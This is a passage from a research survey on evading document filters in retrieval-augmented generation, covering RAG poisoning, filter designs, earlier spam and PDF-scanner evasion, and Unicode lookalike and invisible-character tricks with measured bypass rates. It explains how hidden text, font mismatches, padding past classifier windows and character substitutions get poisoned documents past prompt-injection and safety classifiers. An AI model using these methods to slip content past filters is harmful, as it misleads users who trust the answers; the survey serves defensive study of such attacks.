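# Surface-form evasion of document filters in retrieval-augmented generation

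## How document screening works and what counts as a change of surface form

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents when a user asks a question, and a language model answers from them rather than from its training alone. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to Facebook's AI research team in 2020. Products such as Perplexity and the AI Overviews in Google Search now use it. Anyone who can get a document into the collection can influence the answers, so many operators screen documents with an ingest filter, a rule or classifier that accepts or blocks each document before it enters the searchable index.

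Surface-form evasion means getting a document past such a filter by changing its surface form (its layout, formatting and encoding) while keeping its message the same. The document is usually a poisoned document, which an attacker plants so that the system retrieves it and gives the answer the attacker chose. The filter may block it in one layout and accept it in another, although a person would read the same false claim in both.

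### From file to answer

*Securing the RAG ingestion pipeline*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, uses the example of a guide that explains how to download a company's software. The guide arrives as a file, perhaps from a public website. Software called a parser recovers the file's text as a character string, the extracted text. A person who opens the file sees the rendered page instead. Unless the operator adds a special step, no later stage of the pipeline uses the rendered page.

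A splitter then cuts the extracted text into passages, either at a fixed length with some overlap or at section boundaries. The length is a compromise because, according to Mu and colleagues, long passages bury the central idea and short ones break up the meaning. Next, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The system stores these vectors in the index.

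All of this happens before anyone asks a question. When an employee types one, the system embeds it too and compares it with what it has stored. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, whose attack later studies reuse, write the comparison as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where Q is the question, T a stored text, f_Q and f_T the models that embed them, and Sim a similarity measure such as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The retriever returns the k texts with the highest scores, and experiments often set k to five. Some systems reorder the results with a finer model. The software then puts the texts and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes its answer.

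The attack in the AWS example relies on the parser extracting text that people can't see. An attacker adds a second, malicious download link in white text on a white background. The employee who collects the file sees an ordinary guide, but the parser extracts both links, and the chatbot may later give users the malicious one.

A filter can sit at several points along this route, and its position determines which version of the document it receives. A malware scanner checks the raw file. AWS recommends one for uploads, along with a separate check for prompt injection, meaning text in a document that a language model treats as an instruction. Text filters mostly run after the parser and read the extracted text, whole or in passages. Filters that compare vectors must run after the embedding model. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, a commercial classifier, checks documents and user prompts shortly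 before the model generates its answer. The same detector can often be used either at ingestion or after retrieval. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, designed their filter to run before indexing but also applied it to documents after retrieval, with identical verdicts.

### What each kind of filter reads

Word rules look for fixed strings. The filter in *TriShieldRAG* adds 0.5 to a document's score if the document contains a target question word for word, 0.4 if it is under 400 characters long and includes a short question-like sentence, and 0.3 if it uses a stock assurance such as "verified records". The filter blocks any document that scores 0.5 or more, so only a quoted question is enough by itself. Checking for quoted questions requires a list of target questions, which an operator screening documents in advance may not have.

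Word rules are crude, but they hold up well against more elaborate tools. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, planted instructions to AI reviewers in commercial contracts and ran eleven published classifiers on them. Five word patterns caught 22.2% of the planted instructions. They raised false alarms on 0.29% of one set of 683 clean contracts and on none of another set of 510. No classifier beat the five patterns on both detection and false alarms.

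Perplexity filters measure how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p(token | preceding tokens). Gibberish scores high and fluent prose scores low. Attackers now have language models write their poisoned documents, so the documents are fluent, and Mohanty and colleagues give this as the reason the method fails. Their own filter replaces perplexity with a cheaper measure of repetition:

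p = min[1, 0.6(1 − ω) + 2.0 · max(0, ε − 0.12)].

Here ω is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, and ε is the most frequent word's share of the text. If no word exceeds 12% of the text, p reaches 0.5 only when ω falls to one sixth or lower. Ordinary paragraphs are much less repetitive than that. The measure will stop a page that consists of little more than a few repeated keywords.

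Duplicate checks compute a fingerprint of each document and discard repeats. If the check uses exact fingerprints, changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so an attacker who generates each document separately gets past it without deliberate evasion.

Distance filters measure how far a document's vector lies from those of the existing collection. *TriShieldRAG* computes o = 1 − cos(v, c), where v is the document's vector and c is the centre of the collection, and gives o a weight of 0.7 in the combined score. If the other detectors return zero, the filter blocks a document only when o reaches about 0.71, which means a cosine of 0.29 or less. That would catch a document on a subject unrelated to the collection, but a poisoned document is about something users ask, so its vector tends to lie among those of legitimate texts on the same subject.

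Learned classifiers are small models that developers train on labelled examples. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* comes in versions of 86 million and 22 million parameters and labels a text "benign" or "malicious". It processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises users to split longer texts and scan every part. Meta trained it on known prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that try to defeat a model's safety rules). A poisoned document that only states a false fact contains neither. Heimann and colleagues found a similar weakness in all eleven classifiers, which were close to useless against sentences that claimed some authority over the review without giving an order.

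A large language model can also act as the filter, though it costs more. Heimann and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 apply a two-part test that asked about an instruction's target and its effect. Opus flagged none of the clean contracts and scored every altered contract above its clean original. This is a very good result, but the instructions came from fixed templates rather than from someone probing Opus for weaknesses.

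### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this literature can add documents to the collection. Mohanty and colleagues rule out tampering with the retriever, the embeddings, the language model or the defence. Zou and colleagues are stricter and don't let the attacker see the stored texts or query the language model, whereas *ShieldRAG* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker read the collection. Studies also differ on whether the attacker knows the retriever's internal parameters (the white-box setting) or not (the black-box setting).

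An attacker who cannot alter a filter may still know exactly how it works. If the filter's rules and thresholds are published, reading the paper is enough to learn them. An adaptive attacker uses that knowledge to change the attack.

The most disputable assumption is that the attacker can add or edit documents in the collection. Anybody can post a web page for a crawler to collect, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. But *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes that many RAG systems draw on a fixed, curated collection to which few people can write. For a staff handbook with three editors, the realistic attacker is an insider, or an outsider whose file an editor uploads without much thought.

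### A formal definition

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) developed a suitable framework in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, while studying Android malware. They separate an object, such as an app or a document, from its features, the numbers that a classifier computes from it. An attacker can change the features only by editing the object, so the attack is a search for edits that lower the classifier's score under four constraints. The edits must be available to the attacker, preserve the object's semantics, look plausible to a human inspector and survive automatic preprocessing.

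For document filters the definition can run as follows. Let d be a poisoned document, m(d) its message, s the filter's score, θ the threshold at which the filter blocks, and q the target question. A transformation T, drawn only from changes to layout, formatting and encoding, is a surface-form evasion if

- m(T(d)) = m(d);
- s(d) ≥ θ and s(T(d)) < θ;
- the retriever can still return T(d) for q, and T(d) can still lead the model to the attacker's answer.

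The definition requires s(d) ≥ θ because a change of layout counts as evasion only if the filter would have rejected the original. The two versions must also carry the same message. No general procedure can decide whether two programs mean the same thing, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence relative to a set of tests. For a document, a workable test is whether careful readers draw the same claims from both versions.

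Their definition requires that every cleaning step A that the system applies leave the changed document T(d) as it is, so that A(T(d)) = T(d). The usual cleaning step in a RAG system is normalisation, which rewrites text into one standard form before inspection, so a change that normalisation undoes does not help the attacker.

### Three conditions for success

Zou and colleagues derived two conditions for a poisoned document to work. The retriever must return it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must produce the attacker's answer when given the document as context (the generation condition). An ingest filter adds a third condition, because the document must first pass the filter to enter the index.

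Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the altered documents pass the filter, the retriever returns 50% of those, and 80% of the returned documents change an answer. Out of 100 altered documents, 90 enter the index, 45 reach a prompt and 36 change an answer, for an overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36.

The 0.9 is the evasion rate, the share of malicious documents that pass the filter. The attack's success also depends on the other two figures. If a heavier alteration got every document past the filter but garbled the text so much that the retriever returned only 0.2 of them, success would drop to 1.0 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Real attacks involve the same trade-off. The black-box version of *PoisonedRAG* puts the target question into the document to help retrieval, but the word rule in *TriShieldRAG* penalises that string most heavily.

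The 0.36 figure is a rate per document, whereas the attack success rate is the share of target questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Wei and colleagues count a question as a success only if the response supports the attacker's answer and does not support the correct one. Suppose an attacker plants five documents per question and one effective document is enough. If the documents' outcomes were independent, the attack success rate would be 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 0.89. If the five shared a template and succeeded or failed together, it would stay at 0.36.

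### Four causes of evasion

Some filters rely on a formatting cue that malicious documents happen to share, and an attacker can evade them by leaving it out. Pierazzi and colleagues call such features fragile and give layout, such as spaces or tabs in source code, as an example that is trivial to change. Heimann and colleagues found a similar dependence on wording rather than layout. They built 504 sentences that varied an instruction's purpose, addressee and opening, among other things. Without any opening, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave an average score of 0.038 out of 1. Adding the stock phrase that tells a model to ignore its previous instructions raised the score by 0.900, yet the classifier flagged harmful instructions no more often than harmless ones. A filter that depends on a missing title or a quoted question fails in the same way when an attacker changes that cue.

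Characters can also be encoded differently. Software compares characters by their code values, while people compare their shapes, so a word rule can miss a spelling from which a capable language model may still recover the intended word. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an openly released safety classifier and treats this as a problem of training data. Its developers applied mechanical changes of encoding, spacing and wrapping to 210,396 source records. They disguised harmless and harmful texts in the same ways so that the classifier could not learn to treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. They aimed to cover common disguises, not to teach the model to decode arbitrary ones, so an unfamiliar encoding may still get through.

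File structure is another cause, since two programs can extract different text from the same file. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that drawing a PDF page and extracting its text follow separate paths. If the filter and the indexing software use different parsers, the filter may approve text that differs from what the model receives.

The remaining cause is length. A filter with a fixed window has to cut a long document, and *HaloGuard 1.0* describes two ways attackers exploit this. They add harmless filler until the harmful part lies beyond the window, or they spread the harmful part out so that each region looks innocent. To counter this, *HaloGuard 1.0* uses overlapping windows, any one of which can flag the whole document. With windows of 4,096 tokens that advance by 2,048, a 10,000-token text takes about four passes, compared with one under truncation.

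Overlap closes the gaps between windows, but harmless text inside a window can also weaken the signal. Heimann and colleagues scored the same instructions alone and then inside contracts. ProtectAI v1, a public classifier, flagged three of four conventionally worded instructions when they stood alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. The effect varies a great deal by model. Horizon Labs trained its classifier on injections in documents, and it flagged all four instructions alone and 99% of the contracts that contained them. The content of the surrounding text also matters. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), placing an instruction in a coherent, harmless document pushed ProtectAI v2's score towards zero, while meaningless padding of the same length raised it. Cutting documents into smaller pieces has not solved the problem. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection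 in long texts, found no detector with a good balance of false alarms and misses across the segment sizes it tried.

### Two mismatches that people confuse

A view mismatch is a difference between what two readers of one document receive. The familiar case is the white text in the AWS example, where the readers are a person and a parser. Liu and Ming describe this case with two sets: V(D), the claims a person can see in document D, and X_e(D), the claims in the text that extractor e produces. Hidden text adds a claim to X_e(D) that is not in V(D). A claim can also be in V(D) but missing from X_e(D). *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a manual whose pressure limit is outside the main body, so a person can read it but an extractor that handles only the body drops it.

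Hidden text gets past a human reviewer, but hiding text does not by itself get a document past an automated filter. If the filter receives the same extracted text as the model, that text includes the white link in full, though it may not indicate that the link was invisible on the page.

An automated filter fails under other circumstances. It may process different text from the model because it uses another parser or only covers the first 512 tokens. It may also receive the same text but compute features that don't capture the information the model uses. For example, a word rule may search for a quoted question when the document makes its false claim without one. In this second case, no text is hidden from a person, the filter or the model.

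This distinction determines which repairs can work. AWS suggests rendering each file as an image, recovering the text by optical character recognition and indexing only the result. This removes white text and brings the indexed text much closer to what a person sees on the page. However, it preserves a visible false claim in an unsuspicious layout. It also offers no protection if the operator screens the recovered text but indexes the original file, because the filter and the model would then process different text.

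### How this differs from rewriting the content

An attacker can also leave the formatting alone and change the words. One attack that Wei and colleagues test adjusts sentences to rank higher with the retriever. Another, One Shot Dominance, surrounds the false answer with a chain of invented evidence, institutional endorsements and recent dates. Normalisation cannot reverse these changes because they alter what the document says or how it argues.

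Rewriting can also defeat a filter. When Heimann and colleagues had a language model write new instructions with little syntactic overlap with the originals, detection by two of the classifiers, PIGuard and ProtectAI v1, dropped sharply. But rewriting is more work for the attacker than changing the layout, because each new wording may affect retrieval and persuasiveness and needs checking for both. A layout change can leave the persuasive passage unchanged, and one template may work for hundreds of documents. Layout changes are also a useful test for defenders, because if the verdict changes while the message stays the same, the filter was responding to something other than the message.

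An attacker can also do the reverse, keeping a document's surface form intact but making its message false by replacing a value. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) presents a detector that combines five signals, including suspicious phrases, odd formatting and contradictions between documents, but none of them is designed to detect such substitutions.

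## Earlier filters that were evaded the same way: spam, search engines and PDF scanners, 2004 to 2020

Email providers faced this problem about two decades before RAG operators did. Their statistical filters learned from labelled mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages. Spammers responded by breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) reports that they also made heavy use of HTML, the markup behind web pages and formatted email, to hide such words from filters.

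In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu listed layout tricks, letter substitution and random text among spammers' methods, and judged that none had yet been very effective against statistical filters.

### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) objected to the assumption behind nearly all data mining that the data stay the same whatever classifier people deploy. They modelled spam filtering as a game between the filter's operator and the spammer. The operator gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, most of all from blocking a legitimate message. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each message that gets through and incurs a penalty for every change to it, since an advert altered beyond recognition doesn't sell anything. If the penalties exceed the gain, the spammer leaves the message alone.

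They worked out both players' best moves for naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter. It treats words as independent of each other and adds up their contributions:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legit | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)].

Here x is the message and xᵢ is one of its features, such as whether it contains a given word. The filter blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Because each word contributes separately, the spammer only needs the fewest changes that bring the score down to the threshold. For example, with invented numbers, if a message scores 3.0 above the threshold and each innocuous word lowers the score by 0.25, adding twelve such words gets it past the filter.

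One of their two test collections held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In each message, the spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters or substitute up to 20 synonyms. The table gives the results for the mildest of three penalties on false alarms.

| Spammer's method | Spam the ordinary filter missed (of 481) | Spam the adversary-aware filter missed (of 481) |
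|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not applicable |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding characters | 477 | 94 |
| Swapping in synonyms | 408 | 164 |

For each incoming message, the adversary-aware filter calculates which spam messages an optimal spammer would have turned into it, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. It recovers almost all the performance that the ordinary filter lost to added words. But this requires the filter to predict the spammer's strategy exactly and the spammer to be unaware of the defence. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of a perfectly informed attacker unrealistic.

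Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for more rounds, and it never settled. Words that the spammer added became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. The words then stopped being signs of spam, and the spammer used them again.

### Good words without inside knowledge

In the same year, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* measured how well a spammer could do without seeing inside the filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled and tested them on 10,000 messages from the following week. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all its word weights jointly to separate spam from legitimate mail. They fixed the false alarm rate at 10% and estimated how many words a spammer would have to add to get the median blocked spam message through.

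Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cited the study as evidence that random or common words don't defeat naive Bayes. A spammer could build a better list, without sending the filter any test messages, by comparing published text with a public archive of spam and choosing words that were much more frequent in the published text. With the best source text for each filter, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

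Test messages cut the number of words further:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the filter | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Thorough search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The value of the thorough search depends on how many people the spam can reach. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million emails delivered, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter guarded only 1,000 accounts.

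Maximum entropy filters were more accurate than naive Bayes but easier to evade. They missed 31% less spam on ordinary mail, but they gave a few words very large weights, so a spammer who found those words needed to add only a handful. When Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words per message from lists found by testing, the amount of spam maximum entropy blocked fell by more than 99%. The amount naive Bayes blocked fell by 63% or 87%, depending on the list.

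Retraining on the altered messages brought both filters back to roughly their original performance, but the retraining and test messages drew on the same word lists. The experiment therefore measured resistance only to an attack the operator already had examples of. Lowd and Meek acknowledged this limit, writing that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers find new words. They also considered detecting spam by looking for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer could hide the words in ordinary paragraphs from the internet.

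Adding words changes a message more than altering its layout or encoding does, but it leaves the sales pitch intact. The filter fails because it scores features the spammer can easily change. Virus Bulletin showed that spammers could exploit the email filter POPFile because it counted every repetition of a word, whereas rivals such as SpamBayes counted only the messages containing it.

### Hidden text in search engines

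Website owners wanted to rank higher in search results rather than get past a block. Early search engines relied heavily on the words in a page, so an owner could fill it with popular search terms in the same colour as the background, much like the white link in the AWS example. In cloaking, a more elaborate method, the web server sends one page to the search engine's crawler and another to human visitors. The server tells them apart by details of the request, such as the name of the requesting software.

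Search engines gave more weight to links from other sites, which a site's owner can't write as easily as text. Owners then manipulated links too, and Dalvi and colleagues cite the resulting cycle of changes to ranking functions as another example of their game. Google forbids deceptive hidden text and cloaking, and sites that break these rules can rank lower or disappear from the results. An engine can check for violations by rendering a page as a browser would, or by fetching it again while posing as an ordinary visitor. It can't ban all invisible text, because legitimate pages contain collapsed menus and descriptions for blind users' screen readers.

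The threat of removal deters businesses that depend on search traffic year after year, but it would not deter someone who needs to get only one document into a company's index and can submit the next one under another name.

### PDF scanners

PDF malware was harder for attackers to disguise, because a careless edit can break the malicious code. PDFrate, an online scanner, estimated how likely a file was to be malicious from 202 features, including its size, its number of fonts and the length of the author's name. It extracted these features by searching the raw bytes for text patterns, whereas a PDF reader uses the file's index to find each object.

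In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov inserted dummy content that PDF readers skip but the PDFrate classifier counted, which gave them direct control over about a third of its features. For each of 100 malicious files, they imitated the feature values of 30 harmless ones, tested the results on their own classifier and submitted the best to PDFrate. All 100 files came from PDFrate's training data, which should have made them easy to recognise.

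PDFrate originally scored 97 of the files at 100%. After the changes, the median score was between 28% and 42%, depending on how much the attackers knew. A second attack relied only on knowledge of the features. Its median score was within six percentage points of the best result by attackers who also knew the training data and the algorithm. A separate scanner, Wepawet, confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

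PDFrate's designers had foreseen some form of evasion and proposed adding simulated attacks to the training data. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked well when the simulation matched the attack. The defence left accuracy below 10% against their own attack, and only training on that attack restored it.

They acknowledged that their insertions were trivial to detect for anyone who knew what to look for. PDFrate's crude way of reading files might therefore have explained the whole result. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, ruled this out by editing the PDF's objects directly. They attacked a copy of PDFrate and a second classifier, Hidost, which checks for 6,087 structural paths, or routes through a PDF's tree of objects. Hidost's designers had reported that the strongest imitation attack they could devise raised the number of missed files only from 28 to 30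 out of 5,000.

Xu and colleagues automated the search for evasive variants:

1. A program randomly deleted, inserted or replaced objects in a malicious PDF, taking new material from three harmless files.
2. The classifier scored each variant.
3. A sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, opened the variant in a vulnerable PDF reader and checked whether it still made the same network requests.
4. The program discarded broken variants, kept the promising ones and repeated the process for up to 20 generations.

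The search by Xu and colleagues found working variants of all 500 malicious files that evaded PDFrate, and did the same against Hidost. On one desktop computer, it averaged 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and five for Hidost. Xu and colleagues had started with an archive of 10,980 files and dropped most of them because the sandbox did not reproduce their behaviour. Hidost already missed 882 of the remaining 1,384. They excluded any file that either classifier missed, so the 100% success rate applies only to files that both classifiers had blocked before the attack.

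One variant's PDFrate score fell from 0.998 to 0.43 when the program inserted some pages from a harmless document. Of the resulting changes, the increase in the number of fonts from none to 70 had the largest effect. Malware writers rarely put any text in their files, so a lack of fonts had been a good sign of malware in the training data. But the malicious code works just as well with fonts.

Running both classifiers would not have helped much, because variants made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files. The reverse was true for only two. Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the classifiers' scores, which guided their search, might make their method infeasible. A year later, *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) reported 100% evasion of the same two classifiers without using the scores.

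### PDF Mirage

A PDF stores text as character codes, and a font inside the file determines the shape that appears for each code. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) used fonts whose shapes did not match the codes, so people read one text on the page while software extracted another.

Markwood and colleagues used this attack against three kinds of service. Some academic conferences, including INFOCOM, assign papers to reviewers by comparing texts automatically, and the attack let a colluding author and reviewer get matched. The researchers also used it against the plagiarism checker Turnitin, aiming for a small similarity score because zero might look unnatural. Finally, they got Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo to index documents under keywords unrelated to the visible page.

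Running optical character recognition on every page would have exposed the mismatch between visible and extracted text, but the services avoided it because of the computation required. Liu, Lu and colleagues describe a less demanding check in a patent filing, *Content masking attacks against information-based services*. Their method draws a character with the file's own font, recognises the resulting shape and compares it with the stored code. Most documents reuse a small set of characters, so this can take much less computation than recognising every page. Attacks on language models from 2025 onwards use PDFs with the same kind of mismatch.

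### Changing numbers and changing real files

The framework of Pierazzi and colleagues explains why some of these attacks were more convincing than others. In a feature-space attack, a researcher looks for a change δ to an object's feature vector x such that x + δ gets a harmless verdict. No real file may have those features. A problem-space attack edits the object itself, and the result is

x + δ + η,

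where η stands for side-effect features, the further changes that come with keeping the object valid and working. In PDFrate's case, a longer author name also increases the file size, which alters the relative position of other parts of the file.

Side effects can make an attack that works in simulation fail in real files. PDFrate's designers simulated an attack by giving the most important features random values typical of harmless files, and detection fell sharply. When Šrndić and Laskov built actual files to match, the attack was ineffective. They could directly modify only five of the ten most important features, and each change also altered other features.

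Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. A feature-space attack is not sufficient, because the attacker must also be able to produce the required feature values through valid edits. This is almost automatic for images, since an attacker can set each pixel separately. Attackers have much less freedom when editing software and documents.

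Pierazzi and colleagues evaded malware classifiers despite these constraints. They transplanted code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, behind conditions that are never true, so the new code never runs. Using about 170,000 apps, they tested the attack on a well-known classifier, DREBIN, and a hardened version that spreads its weights over more features. Every malicious app that their tool modified without a software error evaded detection. The hardening only meant that they had to add more features, and modifying an app typically took a few minutes.

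A document attack has to satisfy the same kind of constraints. For example, an attacker can easily calculate how many distinct words would bring a document below the threshold for *TriShieldRAG*'s repetition score. But the attacker still has to write those words into the document, which will change its length, its embedding vector and possibly its message. An evasion rate measured by editing feature vectors alone does not account for any of this.

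### What carried over to retrieval systems

Like the older systems, document filters depend on incidental cues and have parsing gaps, and retraining protects them best against attacks the operator has already seen.

The attacker's task after passing the filter has changed much more than the evasion itself. Spam only had to reach an inbox where a person might read it, and a malicious PDF did its damage once someone opened it in a vulnerable reader. For a poisoned document to work, the retriever must also return it and the model must base its answer on it. These two conditions from *PoisonedRAG* fit the framework of Pierazzi and colleagues, who invited others to add constraints.

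These conditions make some of the old methods less useful. A spammer could add a hundred innocuous words with little drawback, but in a RAG document they may move the passage's vector away from the target question. If the splitter puts them in a separate passage, they don't hurt retrieval, but a filter that scores passages one at a time will score the false claim without the padding.

Testing is also harder for an attacker who poisons documents. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the sandbox showed fairly clearly whether a variant still worked. But whether a poisoned document works depends on the other documents in the collection, which an outsider often can't see.

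Hidden text in web pages is the closest precedent, because those pages, like documents planted in a RAG corpus, had to rank well for a particular query. But a search engine returned a link, and the user could open the page and see that it was irrelevant. A RAG system may put a planted document's false claim directly into its answer, and the user may never open the source.

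## Character encoding and the limits of normalisation, 2021 to 2026

The PDF Mirage attack needed files with doctored fonts, but people and software can also read plain text differently. Computers store text as numbers, and nearly all computers use Unicode, a standard that assigns a number to every character in most of the world's writing systems. Unicode had 143,859 characters in 2021, and many different sequences of them look the same on screen.

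Spammers found this out early. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, mention a 2018 discussion among developers of the email filter SpamAssassin about invisible characters in extortion emails. They describe four kinds of change that a reader is unlikely to notice:

- **Lookalike letters.** The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "a" have the same shape in most fonts but different numbers.
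- **Invisible characters.** Some characters have no shape or width and only affect formatting, such as where a line may break or whether neighbouring letters join.
- **Reordering marks.** Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, so Unicode includes marks that control the direction of the display. They can make the displayed order differ from the stored order.
- **Deletion characters.** A stored backspace can remove a letter from the display while the letter stays in the file.

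### How one letter breaks up a word

Before a language model or text classifier processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens and replaces each one with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary from a large sample of text by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces. Common words become single tokens, while rare strings stay split into several.

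The sentence "The library opens at nine" has 25 characters including spaces. If each word is one token, the average is 25/5, or 5.0 characters per token. If someone replaces the "a" in "library" with its Cyrillic lookalike, the sentence looks the same, but the vocabulary has no entry for the mixed word, so the tokenizer might split it into "libr", the lookalike and "ry". The sentence then has seven tokens and an average of 3.6 characters per token. If one lookalike each in "opens" and "nine" also added two tokens per word, the total would be 11 and the average 2.3.

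Those splits are invented, and real ones vary by tokenizer. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) measured an example with a simple cipher instead of lookalikes. They shifted each letter of a 613-character English passage three places along the alphabet. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the passage went from 128 tokens to 294, or from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1.

The information a classifier loses depends on its tokenizer. Older models replaced anything outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" token, which discarded the letter. Tokenizers that fall back on bytes keep the information, but in fragments that were rare in the classifier's training data. In both cases, what the classifier learned about the token for "library" no longer applies.

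*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured how replacing characters with lookalikes affects a classifier that detects AI-written text. The classifier caught every unaltered sample. It missed 13% of the samples when 5% of the characters were replaced, about 15 per text, and 41% when either 20% or 30% were replaced.

### Eight models in 2021

*Bad Characters* tested five open-source models and three commercial services on translation, detecting toxic language, judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising names and identifying emotions. For each input, a search program tried combinations of up to five changes and kept those that did the most damage. It could query the model without limit but had no access to its internals.

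Of these tasks, toxicity detection is the most similar to filtering documents at ingest. On 250 toxic sentences, lookalike characters, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's open-source classifier by up to 75%. The search for these changes took 18 seconds per sentence on average. Invisible characters had no effect on the classifier, probably because its tokenizer discarded them, or on the models for names and emotions.

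In the sentence-comparison task, the attackers tried to make the model return a particular one of three verdicts. They succeeded up to 80.0% of the time with five changes, compared with about a third of the time with none, because one of the three verdicts was already the right one. The success rate was still 79.6% when the model returned only its verdict, so hiding the probabilities gave almost no protection, as with the PDF classifiers.

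The inputs were mostly single sentences, so five changes could affect much of the text. Five changes to a page of several hundred words would have less effect, unless they altered the few words that decided the verdict.

More recent classifiers have the same problem. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detection systems, five of them on prompt injections. Character changes got those injections through at average rates from 20% to 88%, depending on the system. In *Prompt Overflow*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) got past all four detectors they tested by padding and splitting long texts, with peak bypass rates between 92% and 100%. This worked because the detectors process short windows while the language model receives the whole text.

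### Whether a search still finds the document

A change that disrupts the filter may also disrupt the retriever. The best measurements come from Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023), who made altered copies of Simple English Wikipedia for *Boosting Big Brother*. They indexed all 224,219 articles in Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that matches words. For Google and Bing, they put 100 articles online in several versions, but after a year of effort they still could not get some versions indexed.

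They then searched for each article by its ordinary title and checked whether the altered page appeared among the first results. The table shows how much more often the search missed altered pages than unaltered ones. It leaves out deletion characters, which produce visible flaws in most browsers.

| Change made throughout the page | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100% | 98% | 99% |
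| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 98% | 99% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 98% | 99% |
| Lookalike letters | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Reordering marks | 100% | 77% | 99% |

The first three rows list invisible characters. Google handled two of them, the joiner and non-joiner, perhaps because they occur in ordinary text in languages such as Hindi and Persian.

The attackers in this study benefited when ordinary searches missed their pages. In the study's hypothetical example, someone promotes a fake drug on social media under an altered name. A victim who copies the name into a search engine finds only the promoter's websites, while everyone else never comes across them. But an employee who types a question into a company chatbot uses ordinary letters, so a document altered this heavily would almost never reach the prompt.

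However, the study changed every character or reversed the whole text, whereas someone trying to evade a filter might change only a few words. A lexical search engine adds up the scores of matching words, so a page with three altered words can still rank well on the others. The exception is when the altered words are a quotation of the target question. *TriShieldRAG* penalises documents that contain such a quotation, and disguising it avoids the penalty but also loses the matches that would have brought the document to the top of the lexical search results.

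The evidence on embedding search is thinner, and *Boosting Big Brother* didn't test any embedding retriever. Embedding models also use tokenizers, so altering words should change a passage's vector. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) cites an earlier study in which changing 10% of the characters altered the tokenization 70% of the time, and adds that lookalike characters make embeddings less able to tell texts apart.

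*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) comes closer to the retrieval setting. It describes attacks on fact-checking systems, which look up evidence for a claim before judging it. A search program made imperceptible changes to the evidence to mislead a classifier, often altering names and main verbs. The changes also affected retrieval, though the program targeted only the classifier. Those attackers wanted the evidence to disappear, but the same side effect hinders an attacker who needs a document to be found. The extent will depend on how many words change and whether the embedding model's tokenizer cleans the text first.

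### Whether the model can read the result

Lookalike characters still disrupted commercial chatbots in 2023. When Boucher and colleagues replaced every letter in a query with a lookalike, Bing's GPT-4 chatbot left out 93% of the sources it would otherwise have cited, and Google's Bard left out all of them.

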